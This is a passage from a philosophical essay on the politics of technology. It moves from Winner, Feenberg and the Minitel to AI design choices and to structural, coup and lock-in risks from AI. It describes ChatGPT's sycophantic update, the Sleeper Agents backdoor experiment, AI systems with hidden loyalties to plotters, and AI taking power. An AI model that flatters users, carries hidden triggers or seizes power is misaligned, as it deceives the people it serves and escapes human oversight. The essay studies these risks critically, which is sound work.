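Winner's most famous example, the low bridges that Robert Moses supposedly built to keep buses from the Long Island beaches, rests on much weaker evidence. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) says the story "turns out to be counterfactual". Winner took it from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, which relied on interviews with one of Moses's engineers and with a planner who spoke almost half a century after the event. Buses could also reach the beaches by other roads. Joerges shows how the story changed as scholars repeated it, until in one version Winner himself had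 discovered the height of the bridges. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, a reply to critics, Joerges (1999) denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account. Winner's argument does not depend on the Moses story, since his harvester example does not require anyone to have intended harm.

The atomic bomb is Winner's example of a technology that requires a particular form of political authority. Any state that owns atomic bombs has to keep them under a central, predictable chain of command. Winner thinks this command must be authoritarian even in a democracy, which can only try to stop authoritarian habits from spreading into the rest of political life. He contrasts the bomb with solar power, whose supporters in the 1970s hoped that households and towns would build and run their own equipment. Solar power suits that arrangement well but does not require it, and utilities and investors now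 own many very large solar plants.

Even the atom bomb can be controlled in a less authoritarian way than Winner claims. Someone has to guard it closely, but a country could still require two elected officials to agree before anyone used it, or let its legislature dismiss the people in charge. These checks would make close control accountable, and control is domination only when it is unaccountable.

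### Feenberg's technical code

Winner says less about why competent engineers, who believe they are following technical criteria, so often produce designs that suit the powerful. Feenberg explains this with what he calls the technical code, a social interest built into a design standard so that it looks like a purely technical requirement.

One of Feenberg's examples is the steamboat boiler. Exploding boilers killed thousands of people in the United States in the first half of the nineteenth century. Engineers knew how to build safer ones, but shipowners objected to the cost, and Congress did not impose effective rules until 1852. Later engineers learned from their textbooks how thick a boiler's walls should be, but they could not have known from the number alone that it was the result of a political fight. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg describes a "technological unconscious" that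 hides the protests behind many of today's standards.

The public won in the case of the boiler, but Feenberg thinks managers have usually won because of what he calls operational autonomy, their freedom to make technical decisions without answering to the people affected. Shareholders mostly leave managers alone as long as the firm meets its financial targets, and the firm owes its workers and neighbours only what the law requires. When several designs would do a job equally well, managers tend to choose the one that preserves their freedom to make later decisions.

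Feenberg's main example is deskilling. A machine that contains the knowledge craftsmen used to have lets an owner hire cheaper workers and set their pace. It also leaves those workers less able to run the factory themselves. Feenberg agrees with Marx that competition forces the owner to buy the machine, even if she isn't greedy and doesn't want power over anyone. Her choice is rational given her situation, so Feenberg doesn't have to say that reason itself is at fault, as Marcuse sometimes did.

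Feenberg also explains why Soviet industry resembled capitalist industry, a similarity that troubled Marcuse. The Soviets adopted Western machines and management methods, and with these came the relations between managers and workers that Western firms had designed them for. On his account, the similarity need not mean that modern technology requires bosses. He admits that this only moves the question of why industry has bosses back to the origins of capitalism, where deskilling is supposed to answer it. He could have added that Soviet managers did not answer to their workers either, so they had their own reasons to like these machines.

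### Cutting down a tree

In his more abstract theory, Feenberg tries to say what Heidegger and Marcuse got right about technology and what they left out. He distinguishes two aspects of every technical act, which he calls primary and secondary instrumentalization.

Primary instrumentalization takes a thing out of its surroundings and reduces it to its useful qualities. A logger cuts down a tree and strips off the branches and bark. Secondary instrumentalization fits the thing back into a social world and gives it meaning. The trunk becomes lumber, cut to a width and thickness that builders use and the law permits.

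Many readers took these for two stages, as if the logger first did something purely technical and society became involved afterwards. But the building trade's requirements determine which trees are worth cutting before the logger picks up a saw. Feenberg accepts some of the blame for the misunderstanding, because his early work said that capitalism had eliminated secondary instrumentalization. He now says that capitalism replaced many traditional forms of it with others. In 2017 he renamed the two aspects causal and cultural functionalization to prevent the confusion.

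If he is right, the essence claim describes half of technology as if it were the whole. Heidegger's river, reduced to water pressure, and Marcuse's worker, reduced to units of time, are cases of primary instrumentalization. All making involves some of this, and it can be violent, but how violent depends on the social world the product has to fit. For example, a forestry law that protects old trees changes what loggers do from the first cut.

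A Heideggerian could reply that the second aspect now just repeats the first, because the boards go to builders who treat houses as investments, and the houses are then sold as stock on the property market. Feenberg therefore needs real cases in which people gave a technology a different social meaning and the technology changed as a result.

### How users changed the Minitel

His best-known case is Teletel, a French computer network that was in wide use years before the web. In *From Information to Communication*, Feenberg traces it to a 1978 report for President Giscard d'Estaing by two senior civil servants who wanted the state to lead France into the information age. The telephone company built the network and gave subscribers a free terminal with a screen and keyboard, the Minitel, officially to replace the printed telephone directory. The planners expected that once enough homes had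 a terminal, businesses would offer them information and services.

Newspaper publishers feared that they would lose advertising and that the state would control the news. One wrote that whoever held the wire, the screen and the computer would have the power of God the Father. After the Socialists won the 1981 election, the government limited the telephone company to the directory and let anyone with a publisher's licence connect a computer and offer a service. The government dropped the licence requirement in 1986.

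People consulted the directory but took little interest in most of the other information. In 1982 hackers turned the technical support channel of a service called Grétel into a way for users to write to each other. Feenberg's accounts differ on how the owners reacted. *From the Information Age to the Communication Age* says they were furious at first, whereas the longer study says their resistance was feeble and perhaps feigned. The owners kept the invention and made a fortune from it. Other companies copied them, often offering sexual chat under pseudonyms, and wrote software that let users introduce themselves and find people with similar interests.

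In the summer of 1985, heavy traffic crashed the network, cutting off banks and government agencies. By 1987 messaging took up 40 percent of the hours that people in France spent on the system. The system also had political uses. During a national student strike in 1986, the newspaper *Libération* ran a service on which students exchanged some 3,000 messages and followed the news every hour.

This is good evidence against the idea that a technology's first purpose determines what it becomes. The officials had scarcely mentioned messaging in their plans, but a few years later Teletel was famous for it. The British system, Prestel, used similar technology but at first did not let outside computers connect, and it had only 76,000 subscribers after five years. Feenberg also notes that Prestel's users had to buy an expensive decoder, while Teletel's terminals were free, so the comparison does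 not show how much of the difference was due to openness.

But the Minitel has limits as a model for democratic change. Messaging users were a minority, and they took up a possibility that was already in the equipment. More importantly, nobody with power lost anything, since the service companies made money and the telephone company kept a share. The case shows that users can redirect a technology when its owners profit from the change. Farmworkers who wanted a different harvester would have had a harder time, because the growers had a strong reason to refuse.

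### What he keeps from Marcuse and what he drops

Feenberg keeps Marcuse's central demand that the machines should change. *Meaning, Being, and Technology in Heidegger and Marcuse* (Feenberg 2010) contrasts this demand with Heidegger's free relation to technology, which would change only people's attitudes. Feenberg also keeps Marcuse's idea that values can become technical requirements. He compares Marcuse's hope to medicine, a technical profession with its own mission, which doctors are supposed to put before the wishes of whoever pays them.

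Feenberg drops Marcuse's condemnation of technology as such. When Marcuse was writing, most people left technical questions to experts, so he saw no alternative within technology and looked for resistance in the protest movements of the 1960s. Feenberg thinks that environmental campaigns, medical controversies and the internet have since brought politics into technology. He also drops Marcuse's idea of a new science. He criticizes the design of devices without doubting the truth of physics, so Habermas's objection to Marcuse's new science does not apply to him.

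Marcuse expected a complete political reversal, whereas Feenberg expects many local disputes. People usually object to one problem at a time, after a product has appeared, and in ordinary language that experts then have to translate. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed the colour and smell of their water, and a scientist who helped them found lead in it. Lead is an element to a chemist, but the residents saw it as a threat to their children and a sign of racial discrimination. Feenberg thinks scientists and residents could work together because a word like "health" means something to both. He admits that the public can be badly wrong, citing the campaign against vaccines.

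Feenberg denies that such demands always make technology more expensive. He borrows the term "concretization" from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who used it for designs in which one part does several jobs. For example, the casing of an air-cooled engine both holds the engine together and cools it. In Feenberg's political version, one design satisfies groups who seemed to want opposite things, as the electric car does for environmentalists and commuters. This surely happens, but he gives no reason to expect it every time. There may be no design that satisfies both workers who want a slower production line and a company that wants a faster one.

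Cressman (2014), in *On Fifty Years of One-Dimensional Man and a Critical Philosophy of Technology*, is sympathetic to Feenberg but worries that studying designs one by one can hide what connects them. He describes arriving at his office after texting, buying coffee, using a transit pass and a key card, and passing several surveillance cameras. A researcher could show that engineers might have built each of these differently, but Cressman experiences them as a whole. Anders similarly argued that devices form a system. If every employer, shop and bus company has its own good reason to record people, redesigning the key card will do little for privacy. Thomson, in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, finds that tensions between Heidegger and Marcuse reappear in Feenberg's theory.

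### Redesign without a change of owner

An obvious Marxist objection is that as long as the same people own the machines, they will accept changes that do them little harm, fight the rest, and take back their concessions once the protest dies down. In a preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner (2020) recalls that many social scientists at first thought it absurd to look for politics in material things when there were more urgent matters such as class struggle.

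Feenberg himself gives some of the best evidence for the objection. The internet once let ordinary people answer the mass media, but he says a few corporations then took control of it and redesigned it to collect personal data. He also says the fossil fuel industry has so far kept its hold on the energy system despite the scientific evidence.

He answers that every new constraint on a business reduces its operational autonomy. A factory that must filter its waste, for example, can no longer make that decision alone. If such constraints kept accumulating, they would eventually produce "a truly democratic technical system", and people would have cleaner rivers in the meantime. He can also point to the Soviet factories, where a change of ownership did not give workers a say.

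The Soviet example is convincing, but it shows only that public ownership is not enough, which the objector can accept. The argument from accumulating constraints is weaker, because a later government can repeal the constraints, as Feenberg's own remarks about deregulation imply. Some constraints also change little. A rule about filters, for example, improves one outcome and leaves all other decisions to the managers. The French rule that opened Teletel to outsiders did more, because it let other people keep adding things that the telephone company had not thought of. The company still owned the network but no longer controlled what it was used for. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* describes the result as "a public platform for private innovation".

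So Feenberg seems right that redesign can matter without a change of owner, provided that people first win some lasting authority over the design. That usually takes a law. In France, an election and a powerful newspaper lobby brought about the law without help from the hackers.

### Three choices in the design of AI

Companies train chatbots partly on ratings. People compare two answers and choose the better one, a program learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the chatbot to produce answers the program scores highly. In Feenberg's terms, this takes a judgement out of the conversation in which someone made it and reduces it to a number. The company also defines "better" in its instructions to raters. To an engineer, the score then looks like a measure of quality, much as the thickness of a boiler wall looks like a fact about boilers. The training objective is therefore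 a good candidate for a technical code.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT within days, because users complained that it flattered them and praised terrible ideas. One cause was that the company had given weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. Users' clicks had therefore helped cause the fault that their complaints helped correct. This supports Feenberg's view that people need to state their objections in words, since a click doesn't show why an answer is bad. But OpenAI alone decided what to do about the complaints, and it had a commercial reason to listen.

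Another choice is whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine how it behaves. If a company keeps them closed, other people can use the model only through the company's service, and the company can monitor those users, change the model or withdraw it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and modify it, including by removing its safeguards. Winner's comparison with legislation fits this choice well, though only the decision to keep the weights closed can be reversed, because a company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

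Open weights give users something like the freedom of the Grétel hackers, and arguably more, because users can alter the system itself. But they do not get the means to train the next model, so if the company stops publishing weights, they will be left with a model that gradually falls behind.

A company can also run a model in its own data centre or let it run on the user's device. Local computing seems more democratic because nobody can read the user's questions or cut her off, but it doesn't guarantee an open system. The Minitel's terminals could do very little by themselves, and a state monopoly ran the network, yet the system was unusually open because anyone could attach a service to it. A phone that ran its own model but accepted only models its manufacturer had approved could be less open than that. Feenberg's theory suggests that who may change the system matters, as well as where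 the model runs.

### Does frontier AI require concentrated control?

Winner's test gives different answers for training the most advanced models and for running them.

Training a large model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, in data centres that can draw hundreds of megawatts. Only a few companies and governments can pay for this, so the scale of training favours concentrated control. But it strictly requires only central coordination, which leaves open who should coordinate. Feenberg distinguishes control from above; control from below, in which people choose their own coordinator; and collegial control, in which skilled people keep much of their independence and a formal right to advise. CERN, a European physics laboratory that belongs to a group of states, has one of the largest machines in the world, yet the physicists on its main experiments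 elect their own leaders. A public laboratory could train large models in a similar way.

Running a model takes far less computing than training it, and weights are easy to copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of its comparable model, o1. The best open models still trailed the best closed ones in late 2026, and the largest open models need a server with several expensive chips, which a university can afford more easily than a household. Even so, many organisations can run a capable model without any leading company's permission. This suggests that AI can be used under either concentrated or dispersed control, as solar power can.

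The better argument for a strict requirement is about danger. If a model could guide a small group through making a pandemic virus, a government would have reason to guard the model's weights as it guards a bomb. Winner discusses a similar worry that efforts to prevent plutonium theft would lead to background checks, wiretaps and informers. Whether AI belongs with the bomb or with solar power may therefore depend on how dangerous the most capable models become, and on whether other defences work.

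Even then, a legislature or a court could hold the model's guards to account, as it could the guards of a bomb. But the model's guards would have far more to decide, because a model is worth having only if people use it, whereas a state can keep a bomb in a silo for decades and hope that nobody ever does. They would decide every day which companies, universities and foreign governments could have access and for what purposes.

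## How AI could take power from people without anyone intending it

According to several recent arguments about AI, people could lose power without anyone deciding that they should. Companies, officials and voters would make choices that seem sensible at the time, but together these choices would leave most people with little influence over the institutions they live under. This loss would be harder to contest than a government's decision about who may use a powerful model it guards, because people know who made that decision.

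### Accidents, misuse and structure

People who discuss AI risk often divide it into misuse, such as a criminal faking a voice to steal money, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division leaves out structural risk, which arises from the incentives and competition around a technology.

The main illustration is the European railway system before the First World War. Its timetables interlocked, so a general staff had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and a government that waited to see whether its neighbour was bluffing might wait too long. Historians still debate how much this contributed to the war. If it did contribute, the railways helped cause a catastrophe while running as their engineers intended and without anyone misusing them.

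Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would change if one person behaved differently. A kinder criminal could prevent many cases of misuse, and a more careful engineer could prevent many accidents. But changing one person's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

A single event can also have more than one kind of cause. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, although it had detected her early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. The crash was an accident, but better engineering alone would not have removed the pressure on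 the engineers.

Structural risk poses a problem for the instrumental view because it could remain even if every user meant well and every device worked. But the danger need not lie in the technology. The railway timetables would have threatened nobody if the European powers had had no reason to fear one another. A law or treaty can sometimes change the incentives while people keep the technology, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

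### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed structural argument about AI. It hypothesizes that people will lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the institutions that now depend on them. This loss would not require a sudden leap in AI's abilities, a coup, or AI systems that seek power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people's work, attention and cooperation to function. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people underestimate it because they have never seen an economy or a state without it.

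In the economy, their example is a cup of coffee. The farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it need not care about the person who drinks it. They supply it because she has money, usually because somebody wants her work. In the United States, payment for labour has made up about 60 percent of national income for more than a century. If AI could do most of this work more cheaply, much of that money would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

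Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ because it could do the new tasks too. The rest of their argument depends on this assumption, because if enough valuable work remained that only people could do, or that customers wanted a person to do, the economy would still need people.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. AI could weaken these checks on state power by doing more of the surveillance and policing, and by producing the wealth that the state taxes.

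The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and customs as things that spread when people adopt them and pass them on. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do, though history shows that it can still do a great deal first. If AI systems wrote and selected most of what people read, and eventually read much of it themselves, an idea could spread without depending on the survival of any human community.

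Their early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and soon even other companies' models could imitate it after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney became famous because people found it funny or alarming, so its spread still depended heavily on a human audience.

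At each step, replacing people with AI may look like an improvement. A court that uses AI to clear its backlog helps everyone waiting for a verdict. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers may save money, and its competitors may have to follow. Expectations can speed up the shift. If students believe AI will soon do translators' work, fewer will train as translators, and publishers will then need AI more.

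Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever while their share of control over events shrinks. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. The relative form can already be domination, since people who live comfortably may still be unable to contest the system that provides for them. Their position would be much like that of a slave with a kind master, except that there might be no person in the master's role.

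### A state that no longer needs its workers

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Relying on AI profits would change the state's incentives.

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. The finance minister could save $5 billion by closing technical colleges and rural clinics. But her officials estimate that a less skilled and less healthy workforce would earn and spend 10 percent less, which would cost the treasury $8 billion. Even a minister who cared nothing for the public would keep the colleges and clinics open.

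Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government now collects $200 billion, but only $10 billion of it comes from workers. Closing the colleges and clinics would still save $5 billion, while a 10 percent fall in what workers earn and spend would cost only $1 billion, so keeping them open costs the treasury a net $4 billion a year. A general strike is also less of a threat. A month without any revenue from workers would have cost the earlier government almost 7 percent of its annual revenue, but it would cost the later one less than half of 1 percent.

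The minister need not be any crueller than before, because her officials are doing the same calculation. But the example shows only what the government would gain from the cuts. The government could still keep the colleges and clinics open for 2 percent of its revenue, and voters could remove a minister who closed them.

Oil states suggest that "neglect" is a slightly misleading word for the danger. The Gulf monarchies spend generously on their citizens, including on subsidised fuel and public jobs, but give them little say in government. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there, and it has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive great oil wealth if they are strong before it arrives.

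The comparison with oil may still understate the problem. Norway taxes its workers heavily and could not run its hospitals or schools without them. The Gulf monarchies need people as soldiers and clerks, even if many are foreigners. A state with sufficiently capable AI might not need people for any of this.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can corrupt one another as well as restrain one another, so the state may not protect workers from the market, and public opinion may not restrain the state. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to influence legislation and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could similarly pay for a campaign against laws that protect them, and the workers would have less money and weaker unions to oppose it with.

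Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. This could prevent poverty, but people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. If the government also regulated AI-made news and entertainment to protect the public from manipulation, it would gain power over what its critics could read and publish.

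This is a good reason to worry about how a country redistributes wealth, but a weaker reason to expect redistribution to fail. A country could give people shares in AI companies instead of an allowance that a minister could cut. It could also write the payment into its constitution. Both measures would make it harder to take the money away quietly, though neither would stop a government willing to use force.

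### Free choices and fixed outcomes

A country that disliked where this was leading might refuse to hand over its institutions to AI. In his 2015 paper "On Technological Determinism", Allan Dafoe explained why refusal can fail. Many historians and sociologists had rejected the determinist view that technology drives social change because they found people arguing and making choices when they studied how particular machines came about.

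Dafoe accepts that people make choices, but he thinks competition can determine which choices last. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled a saying that technology merely opens the door, and added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Every group is free to ignore a new technique, but if one group adopts it and grows richer or stronger as a result, the others must eventually copy it or lose resources to that group.

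Farming may be an early example. In the interview, Dafoe says the health and welfare of the typical person probably fell for a long time after people began farming. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten bands of 1,000 foragers live in the same region and one starts to farm. The farmers eat worse but can feed more children, so their numbers grow by half a percent a year while the other bands stay the same size. After 500 years there are about 12,000 farmers and 9,000 foragers, and the farmers want more land. The foragers may have been right that farming would make them less healthy, but this does not help them keep their land.

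Kulveit and colleagues quote a similar argument about states by MacInnes and colleagues, who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Gradual disempowerment depends on this mechanism, because without it institutions could stop replacing people as soon as the results became unpleasant.

The mechanism works only under certain conditions. Dafoe means it to explain large patterns over long periods, and a particular group could still refuse a technique for a long time. Competition may explain why nearly every army has guns, but not the shape of a particular rifle. So historians can find much choice in the early design of the bicycle without disagreeing with him.

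The competition must also be strong. Japan's rulers deliberately limited their country's technological development for centuries, while no foreign power forced them to change. In 1853 an American commodore arrived in Tokyo Bay with steam-powered warships, and within 15 years Japan had a new government determined to industrialise. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* argues more generally that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion.

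However, strong pressure does not guarantee that a country will adapt. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Japan succeeded in modernising its state while Qing China failed. China's failure fits Dafoe's theory, since the Qing dynasty lost several wars and fell in 1912. But the theory is hard to test with single cases, because it fits both a country that adapts and one that declines. The best evidence against it would be a country that refused a powerful technique under strong competition and prospered anyway.

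Finally, the technique must give a real advantage, and for AI this is the most uncertain condition. A company gains by removing its human supervisors only if AI does better without them. If the supervisors catch expensive mistakes, competition favours companies that keep them. Competition starts to push supervisors out when checking the AI's decisions costs more than the mistakes that checking prevents.

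Governments can relieve some of this pressure by imposing the same rule on every company in their country, but no comparable authority exists over states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Even if every government sincerely held this position, they could all still end up with autonomous weapons.

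### Votes, property and owners

One objection to the argument for gradual disempowerment is that people would still have the vote. Retired people do little paid work, but democracies pay them large pensions, partly because so many of them vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law says. Citizens would find it harder to question a decision that no official fully understood, and a government that no longer needed their cooperation would lose less by ignoring them.

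This reply explains how voters could lose influence without noticing, but not why they would be powerless once they noticed. They could elect a party that promised to put officials back in charge. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI delegates could represent people's interests, which might help voters understand complicated laws. Votes therefore seem to protect people as long as the police and the army respect the result, which is why the automation of the security forces matters so much to the argument.

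People could also keep their property, and anyone with shares in AI companies might grow rich as wages fell. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge, who points out that English landowners began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that owning the old form of wealth does not secure lasting influence, but weak evidence for absolute disempowerment, because many landowners remained rich for generations and the people who overtook them were human. The more immediate problem is that many people own too little for property to protect them.

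Kulveit and colleagues think that even the people who own AI companies could lose control, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for them to supervise closely, and owners who tried would fall behind. If the owners did keep control, a few of them could rule everyone else, which would be a different danger.

Competition among owners could have a similar effect. Suppose two owners start with $1 billion each and earn 20 percent a year. One spends half her profits on things that people want, and the other reinvests everything in more computing. After 20 years the first has about $7 billion and the second about $38 billion, or 85 percent of their combined wealth. A growing share of the economy would go toward further growth, although neither owner had chosen that as a goal for society. But the second owner could still decide to spend his money on people, unless he no longer controlled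 or understood his companies. The argument therefore depends on a prediction about future AI that nobody can yet check.

### From assertions to models

Critics can fairly complain that Kulveit and colleagues assert many of the steps in their argument rather than argue for them. They do include one simple model of wages, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In it, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, presumably because workers become more productive at the tasks they still have, but then collapse before AI can do everything.

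If wages did follow this path, people would feel better off during the years when they still had the most power to change course. A government that watched only wages would therefore notice the problem late. But the model covers only wages, so it cannot show how quickly people who lost income would also lose political influence.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a scenario of this kind as a flowchart. AI becomes more capable and more widely used, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Separating the steps makes it easier to see where someone could intervene, for example by supporting people who lose their jobs. But putting events in order does not show how likely each is to cause the next. The pathway also ends in poverty, so it leaves out a society whose members are rich but have no say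 in how it is run.

Better measurements would help test the argument. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. If AI's share of output rose for years while voters and workers kept their influence, that would count against the argument.

### Would people resist?

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks such scenarios make people far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the scenarios are technologically deterministic and include only feedback that makes matters worse, when people who see a threat also organise against it. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens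 are skilled professionals, and he thinks they may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have lost work or independence because of it. He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, for example, may absorb job losses better because it has stronger traditions of labour protection and social security. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. If that happened early enough, predictions that people will be disempowered might help prevent their disempowerment.

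The charge that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as passive is partly unfair, because they do consider whether people would notice and resist. They answer that AI companies could use their wealth to influence opinion and that states could use AI to detect and suppress unrest. The Luddites are a doubtful precedent, because the British government sent troops against them and the machines stayed. Jedlička grants that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. His examples make a quiet transition unlikely, but they do not show that resistance would succeed.

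His point about different countries also needs an answer to Dafoe, because competition can select among countries only if they behave differently. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the countries with the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an open door that people decide whether to go through, but he does not explain how a country could keep refusing to go through it while its rivals grew stronger. The strongest countries could face serious unrest too, however, and if they slowed down as a result, the pressure on other countries would ease.

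Much therefore depends on when people resist. Jedlička accepts that disempowerment is possible and can imagine it lasting a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts it. If institutions had stopped needing people by then, the revolt would probably come too late. In the invented example, a strike could still force the earlier government to negotiate, but the later one could wait for the strikers to run out of money.

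## How AI could fix power in a few hands or in AI systems themselves

The argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to seize power. In other arguments about AI, a person seizes power, perhaps a president, a general or the head of an AI company, or an AI system acquires power because power would help it reach almost any goal. These changes could be much faster than gradual disempowerment, and people might find it very hard to remove whoever ended up in charge.

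### Armies that cannot refuse

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted the KGB's elite Alpha unit to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, was holding out, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days. Rulers have always depended on people who might refuse orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could end this dependence by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

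The most direct way to fix power in a few hands would be for a head of state to replace the people who carry out his orders with AI systems that obeyed him personally. A developer could also sell an army AI systems that appeared to serve it but were secretly designed to serve someone else eventually. Or a small group that temporarily had much better AI than everyone else could use it to plan a coup, break into computer networks and design weapons.

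Suppose a coup needs ten regiments, and each commander has an 80 percent chance of obeying the plotters. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 percent. If ten copies of one AI system command the regiments instead, they will probably all decide the same way, so the chance is close to 80 percent. The 11 percent figure is too low, because real officers watch each other and a coup can succeed without all of them. But replacing many people with copies of one system could be dangerous even if the system were no more obedient than the average officer.

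Copying could also protect people. If developers trained that one system to refuse unlawful orders, and the training worked, all ten regiments would refuse them. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems in government and the armed forces to follow the law rather than a leader, and they want inspectors to check the systems for secret loyalties.

Inspectors might not find hidden instructions in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Loyalty to a plotter is more complicated than writing bad code, so the experiment does not show that anyone could reliably train a model to have such loyalty. But it suggests that a model's good behaviour in tests is poor evidence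 that it has no hidden instructions.

These scenarios fit the instrumental view less well than they first seem to. They need somebody who wants to seize power, but a decent government might automate its army simply to save soldiers' lives. Its citizens would lose an important protection even though nobody had misused anything. Like the people within range of Anders's hydrogen bombs, they would then depend on every later government being decent too.

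The plotters would have to trust the AI. In *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argues that a human coup of this kind would make it very easy for AI systems to take power, since the plotters could not easily use other people to control the AI systems. If the AI did hand over the country as instructed, that would be some evidence that its developers had made it obedient.

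### Power without successors

Dictators die, and their successors may want something else. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him as head of state, but after Franco's death in 1975 the new king helped Spain become a democracy.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can do, could remove this limit. An institution could then pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution would be technically feasible, not that anyone will build one.

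Their argument begins with the claim that a digital record can last as long as someone keeps several copies and repairs them. Suppose each digit in a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a year. If the institution keeps three copies and corrects them each year by majority vote, it will lose a given digit only if at least two copies get it wrong in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion, and more copies reduce it further.

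Preserving the words of a rule does not settle how people will interpret it. Americans still have the exact text of the 1791 ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" but disagree about what it forbids. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could also preserve an AI system to interpret its rules. Because the system is stored digitally, later generations could run the original and ask it what the founders would have wanted.

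The next premise is that AI systems would faithfully carry out the goals. They would not grow old or retire, and many copies could check one another's work. If one copy began to drift away from the goals, the others could restore it from the original.

The last premise is about enforcement. To last, an institution must be able to defeat anyone who tries to end it. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. This is a very demanding condition, but if it were met, no strong rival would remain outside the institution.

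The premise about faithful execution seems the weakest. Error correction preserves whatever the founders stored, so if they were wrong about what the AI valued, the institution would keep the wrong goals. Its AI systems would also have to learn about situations nobody had foreseen, and learning would change those systems. Restoring the original would undo the learning along with the drift. The founders could have the original approve each change, but it would then have to judge newer systems that might know far more than it did.

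Holden Karnofsky, a prominent supporter of the idea, had similar doubts about how well he had defended it. He had argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no detailed technical report supported it, although he could link to some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* fills in much of the detail about storage, but it cannot draw on experience of AI institutions that have lasted even a decade, because there have been none.

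The doubts about trillions of years matter less for domination, because a regime that kept its opponents out of power for a century would be permanent for almost everyone born under it. Its AI systems would need to stay faithful for only a tiny fraction of the time that Finnveden and colleagues discuss.

### Why very different goals may call for power

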